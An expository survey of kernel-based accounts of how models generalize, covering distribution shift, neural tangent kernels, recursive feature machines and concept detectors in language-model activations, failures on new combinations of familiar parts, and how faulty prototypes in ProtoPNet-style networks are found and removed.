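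They tested the theory on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a kernel derived from a two-layer neural network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but C(k) rose faster for 0s and 1s, meaning the kernel was better aligned with that task. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. With noisy labels, both the predicted and measured errors could rise temporarily as data was added, because the model fits the noise before it has enough examples to average it out.

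A low training error is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) shows that in high dimensions, flexible kernels can fit the training data almost perfectly whether or not they generalize. It also finds that a stronger penalty helps only slightly when the target lies mostly in eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. Those cases need a different kernel or much more data.

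These formulas all describe averages. They can show that a model has hardly learned to use webbing, but to find out why it misjudged a particular bird, we still need each training example's share of that prediction.

### When a shift helps and when it hurts

The fitted function depends only on the training data, so its error at any given input stays the same when the test inputs change. The change only affects how often the test includes inputs where the function is wrong.

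Suppose the kernel model with λ = 1 learns to recognize waterbirds, the target v, from 10 birds. Nine have matching features (webbed feet over water or unwebbed feet on land) and one does not. The solution is f = 0.70u + 0.04v, so the model relies almost entirely on water. For a waterbird on land it gives −0.66, which has the wrong sign. The average squared error is 0.34 on test birds with the same nine-to-one mix, 0.07 if all the test birds have matching features, and 1.41 if only half do. With 1,000 training birds in the same proportions, the solution is f = 0.17u + 0.78v, and the model classifies waterbirds on land correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a related failure, shortcut bias, for new combinations of familiar parts.

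Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give the general formula. For noise-free labels,

error after the shift = error without it + rᵀO′r

where r lists the parts of the target that the model has not learned. The matrix O′ comes from the test averages of products of eigenfunctions, and it is zero if there is no shift. It can have negative eigenvalues, in which case some shifts reduce the error.

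To find such shifts, they took 1,000 images of 8s and 9s and searched for test distributions that would lower or raise the predicted error. The two searches favoured roughly opposite images. The errors of kernel regression and of a neural network with 2,000 units per layer both followed the predictions.

They also kept the test distribution fixed and searched for the best training distribution. With 30 training examples, the best images were close to the centre of their class, much like prototypes. But a selection that works best for a small training set can do worse than random sampling when more examples are available. Linear regression shows why, since a model trained on data that vary in only a few directions learns those directions quickly but never learns the others. If the target depends on one of the missing directions, adding more such examples eventually stops reducing the error.

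Applying these results requires knowing the test distribution in advance, which people rarely do. The derivation also uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, so the evidence for the results rests partly on their close match with experiments.

### When a neural network is a kernel model

The neural tangent kernel is the kernel from Domingos's proof, but measured at a single point, usually the start of training, instead of accumulated over all of it:

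K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes with each weight. Some methods for training data attribution also use this gradient similarity to compare examples. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers of a suitably initialized network become infinitely wide, this kernel stops changing during training. The network then learns exactly as a kernel model does, and fastest along the components with the largest eigenvalues. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the error of a wide enough network likewise approaches that of its kernel model.

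Networks of ordinary width can behave almost like kernel models when training changes them very little. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for kernel behaviour. Each training step must change the output almost in proportion to the change in the weights, and the gradients must stay nearly the same as before training.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, can meet both conditions if the task resembles what the model already does. For example, to judge whether a film review is positive, researchers can add "It was ___" to the review and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible". The model originally learned to fill in blanks, so small adjustments may be enough. In tests on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning with such a prompt often followed the kernel description, but the kernel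 did not perform well without one. The tests used small data sets and models originally trained to fill in missing words, so the result does not cover every kind of fine-tuning.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested error formulas on kernels taken from real image networks, most of them pretrained on the ImageNet photographs. They used generalized cross-validation, an estimate from the 1970s that needs only training data:

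estimated error = training error / (average unfitted fraction)²

Each pattern in the training inputs has an unfitted fraction, the part that the penalty prevents the model from fitting. If the model has fitted nearly everything, these fractions are small, and the formula scales up the training error accordingly. Over 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the actual error, in both absolute and relative terms. A common alternative, based on the size of the model's weights, predicted the opposite of the actual trend, because the weights got larger as the training set grew while the error fell.

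Pretraining helped because it improved alignment, meaning that the leading eigenfunctions of the network's kernel carried more of the target. It did not reduce the number of important patterns the network used to describe images, since the kernel's eigenvalues were more spread out than those of an untrained network's kernel.

However, the formula predicts the error of kernel regression using the network's kernel. It does not predict the error of the network after full fine-tuning, which was lower on all four data sets that Wei and colleagues compared:

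| Data set | Fine-tuned network | Kernel regression | Linear model on last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

The kernel comes much closer to the fine-tuned network than a linear model on the last layer does, but a gap of 1.4 to 6 percentage points remains.

### Kernels that learn what to compare

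The main objection to treating networks as kernel models is that networks learn which features matter, whereas an ordinary kernel stays fixed. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) cites many studies in which feature learning gives networks an advantage. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, illustrate this advantage with two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with a fixed first layer and one with a trainable first layer. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the second learned to focus on the pixels around the glasses and made far fewer errors on new faces.

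Their reply to the objection is a kernel machine that learns its own similarity measure, the recursive feature machine (RFM), which they later published in *Science* in 2024. It starts with a kernel that treats all features alike and then repeats two steps:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression using distances √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), where the matrix M sets the weight of each feature and combination of features.
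2. Measure how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each feature, average this over the training examples, and use the result as the new M.

The second step computes the average gradient outer product, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ, where the gradients are now with respect to the input. Features that strongly affect the prediction get more weight in the next round.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that each layer of a network learns in the same way, so that its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW ∝ M. They prove this only for special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time. In experiments on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between WᵀW and M was above 0.85. RFMs also achieved the best results of their time on two collections of tabular data.

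The matrix M can expose a spurious feature. A network that detected lipstick in photographs was right 90.8% of the time, but M showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. The replacement test is better evidence than a picture of the important pixels alone, because it checks directly whether the network uses them.

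A model that learns its features can still learn the wrong ones. If a spurious feature strongly affects the first prediction, the next round gives it more weight. For the six training birds, one round starting from the Gaussian kernel gives water a weight of 0.10 and webbing 0.09, so the procedure does not single out webbing as the feature that matters. Learning the features also complicates the shares of individual examples. The shares remain exact for the final M, but M also depends on all the examples, so changing a label could change the similarity measure.

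### Finding concepts inside language models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used RFMs to detect concepts such as harmfulness in language models' activations (the numbers in their hidden layers). They start with texts labelled by whether the concept is present, sometimes as few as 64. At each layer, an RFM learns to predict the label from the activations, and the leading eigenvector of M gives the direction that matters most for the concept. A final model combines information from the layers.

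The selected results below use activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the hallucination task and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the other two tasks. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Detector | Hallucinations, accuracy | Harmful requests to agents, F1 | Toxic chat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFMs, combined by an RFM | 93.8% | 0.833 | 0.751 |
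| Linear regression throughout | 92.9% | 0.825 | 0.754 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 0.127 | 0.544 |

Plain linear regression does almost as well as the kernel method, so most of the advantage over GPT-4o, now an old model, seems to come from reading the activations. The kernel mattered more when the detector could use only one layer. For harmful requests, the best single-layer RFM scored 0.850, compared with 0.669 for linear regression.

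An RFM detector is still an example-based model, so its score for a text is a sum of contributions from the labelled texts, as in ordinary kernel regression. These contributions can help someone find a mislabelled text that led to a false alarm. They explain the detector's score, but not why the language model wrote what it did.

A follow-up study in *Science* in February 2026 applied the method to 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. Finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of "conspiracy theorist", for which the team would use 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other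 things. The team could not test closed commercial models.

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared RFM directions with random ones as a control. Averaged over all layers and 11 tasks, RFM directions detected the concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, depending on the language model, and random directions with 66% to 68%. But at the best layer for each task, random directions reached 87% to 95%, and RFM directions 98% to 99%. A high score at one chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a special direction.

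It is harder to show that the language model itself uses these directions. One test is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to see whether the output moves towards the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that success depends heavily on where the activations come from. They extracted directions for the 512 concepts from each of four positions at the end of the prompt, and the share of concepts they could steer ranged from 27% to 61%. Choosing the position automatically at each layer raised the share to 78%, and further changes raised it to about 95%. Steering may therefore fail because the position was poorly chosen, even if the model represents the concept.

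Successful steering is not conclusive either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. In another experiment, two directions each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt accepts that linear detectors work well, but objects to the assumption that a direction which detects a concept has the same meaning wherever the network uses it.

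## New combinations of familiar parts: two failures derived from kernels

Some inputs, like the landbird over open water, are new only because they combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Handling such inputs correctly is called compositional generalization. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyzed how kernel models handle them. They found tasks that these models cannot solve, and two ways the models can fail at tasks they could solve in principle.

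### Similarity that counts shared parts

Suppose each photograph has two parts, a background and a type of feet. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. The simplest such representation is a list with one entry for every possible part, set to 1 if the photograph contains that part and 0 if not.

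Write κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ for the similarity of two inputs that share no parts, one part or both. The weight of a single part in the representation is then

S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀)

The two parts together account for 2S, and the exact pair accounts for the remaining 1 − 2S, so S is at most 0.5. The plain list of parts has S = 0.5. For the Gaussian kernel used on the seven birds, if each differing part adds 1 to the squared distance, the similarities are 1/4 when both parts differ, 1/2 when one differs and 1 when neither does. This gives S = 1/3, so the exact pair counts as much as either part.

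Infinitely wide neural networks with random weights also preserve the structure. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, adding layers moves S towards zero, so a very deep random network represents only exact combinations, like a lookup table.

Real representations rarely satisfy this assumption. Lippl and Stachenfeld chose it because it leaves shared parts as the only basis for generalizing. If a network already represented ducks and geese as similar, it could apply what it learned about ducks to geese without combining anything.

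### Why the model can only add

A kernel model's prediction is Σ a_i K(x, x_i). If x is a new combination of two parts, no training example shares both of them, so every similarity in the sum is either κ₀ or κ₁. The prediction is therefore

f(x) = κ₀A + (κ₁ − κ₀)(A_background + A_feet)

where A is the sum of all the coefficients, A_background is the sum for training examples with the same background as x, and A_feet is the sum for those with the same feet. The model has effectively given each background and each type of feet a value, and it adds the two values together. For a training example there is a third value, for the exact pair, which lets the model fit any set of labels.

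Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem extends this to any number of parts. The output is always a sum of values for the individual parts and for the combinations of parts that appeared together in training. They call this "conjunction-wise additive". Each value can be traced to the training examples that contain that part or combination.

Sums cannot express every rule. Take six items in two groups, A, B, C and D, E, F, and a model that has to say whether two items belong to the same group. It learns that A = B, B = C, D = E, E = F and B ≠ E. From these facts it follows that A = C and D = F, while A ≠ F and D ≠ C. Suppose a positive output means "same". Since none of the last four pairs was in the training data, the model's outputs must satisfy

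f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. Choosing a different S does not help, and neither does adding training data if these four pairs are still left out.

A sum can express ordering, even though the task looks similar. The model can give each item a rank r and compute r(first) − r(second). Suppose we train it on A > B and B > C, showing each pair in both orders and coding the outputs as +1 and −1. Solving for the coefficients gives f(A, C) = 2S/(1 − S), which is 1.33 for S = 0.4. This output is positive, so the model correctly ranks A above C.

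The same check works for other rules. A model can learn AND and OR from sums, but not multiplication or "exactly one of the two", which has the same structure as the equivalence task.

### The memorization leak

Kernel models get addition wrong, even though it is the ideal task for a model that can only add. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's version, each input is a pair of symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4, and the model must output their sum. The training data contain every pair in which at least one symbol's value is in a small set of p values. If the set is {0}, so p = 1, the model trains on 3 + 0 and 0 + 4 but never on 3 + 4.

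Let κ₀ = 0, κ₁ = 0.4 and κ₂ = 1, so that S = 0.4. Fitting the training data exactly gives the pair (3, 0) a coefficient of 5. The model's output of 3 for this pair is the sum of 2 for the first symbol, 0 for the second and 1 for the exact pair. Its output of 4 for (0, 4) is likewise the sum of 2.67 for the second symbol and 1.33 for the exact pair. For 3 + 4, the model has no value for the exact pair, so it outputs 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of 7.

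Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. The model has learned the right rule, but it produces part of each training answer through memorization, which doesn't help on new examples.

The size of the leak follows from the penalty ‖f‖². Among all functions that fit the training data, the model chooses the one with the smallest penalty. Suppose it assigns a symbol with value v the amount mv and leaves (1 − m)v to the exact pairs. It can reuse the first amount in all p training pairs that have v in that position, at a cost of m²v²/S. It must store the second amount separately for each pair, at a total cost of p(1 − m)²v²/(1 − 2S). The total is lowest when

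m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

All new sums shrink by this factor, provided that the values average zero both in the full set and in the set of p. The table shows the resulting output for 3 + 4:

| Values paired with everything (p) | S = 1/3 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7 |

For S = 0.4, m is 0.67 with p = 1 and 0.89 with p = 4. Only S and p affect m, so it is the same whether the new values lie between the p training values or beyond them, although people usually expect extrapolation to be harder.

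A list of neighbours would not reveal this fault, because with p = 1 the only training examples that share a part with (3, 4) are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and both are relevant and correctly labelled. The leak is also easy to miss in a test that only checks which of two sums is larger, because shrinking all sums by the same factor preserves their order.

Memorization isn't always this harmful. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies data in which some labels follow a rule and others are random. Kernel regression with a ReLU kernel could fit the random labels almost perfectly and still generalize well, but a kernel based on a different nonlinearity could not do both. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) shows that memorizing rare features can help a linear model with new combinations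 that contain them. It also notes that memorization can hurt if the rare features are mislabelled or spuriously correlated with the label.

### Shortcut bias

Spurious correlations cause the other failure. Suppose a kernel model with S = 0.4 trains on two photographs taken over water, a waterbird coded +1 and a landbird coded −1. For a waterbird on land it outputs 0.67, which is correct but reduced by the memorization leak. If inputs that share no parts have similarity zero, adding a correctly labelled landbird on land to the training data lowers this output to 0.47. The background alone now predicts the correct label for two of the three training photographs, and the model relies partly on it because that lowers the penalty.

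With only two parts, this shortcut weakens the right answer but does not reverse it. Lippl and Stachenfeld found reversals in a task whose inputs have three parts, such as a context, a shape and a colour. In context 1 the shape decides the category, and in context 2 the colour does. Three of the six shapes and three of the six colours point to category 1, and the rest point to category 2. The hardest training set leaves out every input whose shape points to category 2 and whose colour points to category 1. These 18 inputs, out of 72 possible, are the test set.

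A sum can solve this task. The training data contain every shape and every colour in both contexts, so the model can learn a value for each pairing of context and shape and for each pairing of context and colour, and set the irrelevant values to zero.

But leaving out those inputs also makes the context informative about the category. Of the 27 training inputs in context 1, 18 belong to category 1, and 18 of the 27 in context 2 belong to category 2. A model can therefore classify two thirds of the training data correctly from the context alone and memorize the remaining third as exact combinations. This strategy gets every test input wrong. In context 1, for example, it predicts category 1, but all the test shapes belong to category 2.

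Each kernel model scored either 0% or 100% on the test because the task is symmetric, so all 18 test inputs get equally good or equally bad outputs. On the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its representation gave pairs of parts a high weight relative to single parts. This relative weight depends on the number of layers and the type of nonlinearity, which people usually choose for other reasons. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity may explain why researchers disagree about whether representing parts separately helps.

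Changing the data is a more dependable remedy. An easier version of the task restores five of the nine missing combinations of shape and colour. Context then predicts only 18 of the 32 training inputs in each context (56%), and a much wider range of representations generalizes. The restored inputs contradict the shortcut, as W1 does among the seven birds.

### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained deep networks on image versions of the addition and context tasks. They replaced each symbol with randomly chosen images from one category, such as different handwritten 7s, and gave the network the images for all parts at once. They used MNIST digits for convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across an image. They used the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 for residual networks, which are deeper convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers,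 and for Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The training sets had 20,000 to 40,000 samples. They ran each experiment ten times, randomly reassigning categories to parts so that chance resemblances between categories would average out.

To vary S, they changed the distance between the images. Local filters mix images that overlap or lie close together, so smaller distances should give the exact pair more weight. Measurements in a middle layer of the convolutional networks confirmed this.

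| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs for new combinations are sums of learned values | Held closely |
| New sums shrink by a constant factor | Held, with more scatter in residual networks and Vision Transformers |
| Less shrinkage when images are farther apart | Held, but the effect was much smaller in Vision Transformers |
| Less shrinkage with larger p | Held |
| Extrapolation is no harder than interpolation | Held except at p = 4 |
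| The hardest context task produces a shortcut | Held: below chance there, above chance on the easier versions |

The first result is the most surprising, since these networks could in principle combine the parts in any way. At p = 4, convolutional networks that had trained on the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 shrank new sums more than those that had trained on −4, −3, 3 and 4, although the formula gives the same factor for both sets. Small fully connected networks departed further from the theory. They got all the new sums right after training with −4 and 4, but after training with −2 and 2 they were right only for values between those two.

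The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Lippl and Stachenfeld measured S for the convolutional networks' neural tangent kernel and found that S changed substantially during training, so the networks were outside the kernel regime. Networks with a higher S at the start of training generally showed less shrinkage, but the amount did not match the formula, and they give no bounds on how far a network can depart from the formula.

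Less tidy representations weaken the predictions further. Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 existing models trained to separate the shape, position and other properties of simple drawings. Averaged over many versions of each task, the outputs were still close to sums, and the models could not solve the equivalence task. But a higher S was not associated with smaller errors on addition.

### Networks that solve the equivalence task

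The theorem applies only to models with a fixed representation. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer on the equivalence task and varied the size of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights, which stay close to their kernel models, failed on new pairs. The networks succeeded when the initial weights were very small, which forces them to learn their own features.

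Training favours solutions that use few distinct units. Inspecting the weights showed that, as a result, one unit ends up covering both A = B and B = C, with identical weights for A, B and C. That unit therefore also responds to A and C, although they never appeared together in training. Convolutional networks also generalized to unseen pairs to some extent. They did not generalize at all when the two digits lay on top of each other, but improved as the digits moved apart.

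Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied a related task, judging whether two inputs are identical, with test inputs that the network had never seen. They show that four hidden units are enough. For inputs z and z′, these units can compute

f = |s(z + z′)| − ρ|s(z − z′)|

where s adds up the entries of a list and ρ is a large number. If the inputs are identical, the second term is zero and f is positive. If they differ, the second term is usually larger and f is negative.

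Networks that changed their features a lot during training found this kind of solution from few examples. Networks that barely changed could learn the task too, but they needed far more distinct training inputs. According to the theory, that number grows at worst with the square of the length of the input lists. (The theorem about sums does not apply here, because the inputs are lists of numbers whose similarity varies.)

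Equivalence is thus a useful test of whether the kernel account still fits a network. If a network did not represent equivalent items as similar from the start but reliably gets new pairs right, it has learned something that a compositionally structured kernel model cannot.

### Orderings with an exception in language models

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) tested language models, which Lippl and Stachenfeld had not done, and used a new task. Nine items are in order, and the model trains on neighbouring pairs (1 > 2, 2 > 3 and so on) plus one exception, 6 > 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 therefore form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The model should memorize the loop and still infer that 1 > 3 and 3 > 7.

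Cheng and Lippl prove that a kernel model gives each item a rank and adds a separate value for each training pair. These values can store the exception, but the exception also distorts the ranks. The penalty pulls ranks towards zero, and the loop breaks the chain that would otherwise keep items 1 to 3 well above items 7 to 9, so the ranks of the first group fall and those of the last group rise. With S = 0.4, the model outputs 0.47 for 3 > 7 without the exception and 0.16 with it. When the exception is included and S is below 1/3, the model gets the order wrong.

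A stronger penalty makes this worse. If similarities are scaled so that κ₂ − κ₀ = 1, then at S = 0.4 any λ above 0.2 reverses the order of items 3 and 7. People often add such a penalty to prevent overfitting, but here it causes a consistent error on new pairs. The order within each group is always right.

Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four language models with one to four billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families. The items were sports teams or poker hands, and the models answered yes-or-no questions about which would win. Some experiments updated all the weights, some updated only the final layer, and others used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change and takes less compute than updating all of them.

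The broad predictions held. Accuracy within each group was generally above chance, while accuracy across the groups varied widely, and some models were consistently wrong. When only the final layer was trained, a stronger penalty eventually pushed accuracy on items 3 and 7 below 50%. It also made the models fail on 4 > 5 and 5 > 6 sooner than on the exception, as the theory predicts. Adding ordered items at the ends did more harm than lengthening the loop.

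The theory does not explain some other results. Lowering LoRA's rank, a setting that limits how complex the change to the weights can be, often improved accuracy, though one might expect it to act like a stronger penalty. Most models also learned the true order of poker hands better than the reverse order when there was no exception. The theory treats all items alike, so it cannot describe the effect of what a model learned before fine-tuning.

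Generalization also depends on where the model gets the ordering. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on neighbouring pairs from a list of seven items. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights and inferred the remaining pairs. When each input came with its own new order, the networks learned to find the matching pair and copy its label, which does not help with pairs missing from the input. Training on some non-neighbouring pairs fixed this, as did earlier training on linear regression problems.

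They also gave seven language models ordering problems, some of which contradicted common knowledge, such as one where a goldfish was larger than a whale. All but the smallest model did better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The difference was largest on problems where common knowledge didn't help.

### More combinations and larger models

According to the leak formula, a model improves when each part appears in more combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this on image models. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 27% to 95% lower than on familiar ones, but it improved when training covered more combinations, even when the total number of images stayed the same. If the representation is a sum of one contribution per part, two combinations for each part are enough for perfect generalization. Such a representation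 corresponds to S = 0.5 in the kernel theory, where nothing leaks.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, are more optimistic about ordinary networks. They found that increasing data and model size was enough for networks to generalize compositionally on tasks with shared structure. In the networks that succeeded, a linear model could decode the parts of the task from the hidden layers. They also report that the success of this decoding is related to how often image generators fail to combine familiar concepts.

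A model can fail on new combinations even when the parts can be read out from its representation. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models start with perfectly separated parts and can still fail. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds consistent evidence that networks encode information in parts, although many earlier studies found that networks handled new combinations badly. For example, networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. One possible explanation the paper gives is that networks may form such representations only for combinations they have already seen. If so, testing the representation on familiar inputs would find the parts but miss the failure.

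Looking at the computation itself gives stronger evidence. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers that were either written out or assigned to variables. The networks generalized to unseen combinations of variables and numbers. The same component did the addition in both cases, so what it had learned from written numbers also applied to variables.

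## Prototype networks: reading the learned examples for faults

In the kernel account of new combinations, each output is a sum of values for parts, such as a background or a type of feet, but the researchers chose those parts in advance. Prototype networks learn the parts from photographs and display them as pictures. A deep network encodes the image, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities between patches of the image and learned prototypes. If a prototype shows something irrelevant, such as the grass behind a bird, a person can see the fault and try to correct it. However, the similarities depend on the deep network's encoding, so they may not match what a person sees in the pictures.

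### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It learns from species labels alone, so nobody has to mark heads or wings. A prediction takes three steps:

1. **Encoding.** Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one patch of the image.
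2. **Comparison.** Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² from the prototype to every cell and converts it to a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. Only the best match in the image counts.
3. **Addition.** Each species has ten prototypes. The score for a species is a weighted sum of all the similarities, and the species with the highest score wins.

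In one example, a clay-coloured sparrow's head had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype for its own species and 1.447 to one for Brewer's sparrow.

Training also has three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes are trained together while the last-layer weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. This stage penalizes wrong predictions, pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all of the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

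The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the encoding of the closest training patch from the same species. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real photograph, unlike the class averages in the simple nearest-prototype rule. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a short distance, the score for the correct species can fall by at most a limited amount. The last stage adjusts the weights in the final sum.

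Many variants followed. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. PIP-Net treats each channel of the encoder's output as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors, and its final sum has no negative weights. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer as its encoder. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on such models, 42 of them about images.

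### One wrong prediction, prototype by prototype

Suppose a small ProtoPNet has two prototypes for waterbirds and two for landbirds, with the starting weights of 1 and −0.5. It receives a photograph of a waterbird standing on grass. The distances below are invented, and the similarities are calculated from them using the formula.

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Added to waterbird | Added to landbird |
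|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed foot (waterbird) | 0.10 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Open water (waterbird) | 3.00 | 0.29 | +0.29 | −0.14 |
| Unwebbed foot (landbird) | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| Grass (landbird) | 0.05 | 3.04 | −1.52 | +3.04 |
| Total | | | +0.82 | +2.39 |

The network wrongly classifies the image as "landbird", with a probability of 83%. The feet alone would have given the right answer, but the grass outweighs them. Unlike a list of neighbours, this table shows which part of the image caused the error.

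Setting both weights of the grass prototype to zero corrects the prediction, with totals of 2.34 for waterbird and −0.65 for landbird. But the open-water prototype has the same fault. For a landbird photographed over water, with the similarities swapped, the network without the grass prototype still predicts waterbird, by 2.54 to 0.53. With the open-water prototype removed too, the network classifies both photographs correctly.

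Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. It learned some sensible prototypes, but also one of coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A patch next to a cancer would therefore count as evidence that the lesion is benign. Someone who knows how clinics take these photographs can recognize the fault from the prototype's picture before the network makes that mistake on a patient.

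### Removing a faulty prototype

Setting a prototype's weights to zero is crude because training fitted the other weights with that prototype present. Ordinary retraining does not solve the problem either, because the training data still contain the shortcut and the network can learn it again.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), by Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues, describes a tool called ProtoPDebug. A person reviews the prototypes and marks which ones the network should drop or keep. ProtoPDebug then retrains the network with added penalties, including one that discourages it from relearning the dropped concepts. An earlier method asked people to mark the irrelevant regions image by image. In the paper's experiments, feedback on whole concepts took less effort and was more effective, since a single judgement applies to every image in which the concept occurs.

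Retraining is slow, though, and may not fully remove the prototype. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it with a method called Proto-RSet. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type that perform almost as well as the best one. Proto-RSet keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and looks for every set of last-layer weights w that performs well enough. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

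loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit therefore form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing prototype j means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid where w_j = 0. The smallest possible increase in loss is then (w_j*)² / (2(H⁻¹)_jj), and if this exceeds the limit, Proto-RSet warns that the prototype cannot go.

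Suppose two prototypes are near-duplicates, each with a weight of 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting one weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5, but by only 0.095 if the other weight rises to 1.9. Donnelly and colleagues give a real example in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two were fairly different. It is therefore worth checking, after removing a background prototype, that its weight has not moved to another one.

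To test the method, they added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The resulting ProtoPNet learned prototypes of the squares. Thirty-one people recruited online then removed every prototype that focused entirely on a square, an average of 80.8 each. The whole task took them about 34 minutes. Donnelly and colleagues also applied other methods to the same choices:

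| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in validation accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Penalize the weights and refit the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, and some of its models became much worse. Refitting with a penalty often left the "removed" prototypes with some weight. Proto-RSet was fast and predictable, but its corrected models were no more accurate on the validation images, so the test mainly shows that people without training can remove prototypes. The test also used coloured squares, which are much easier to spot than most real shortcuts.

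The other test used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories. Donnelly and colleagues judged that ten of the trained network's 21 distinct prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these left 12 prototypes and raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they removed the tenth despite a warning from Proto-RSet, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

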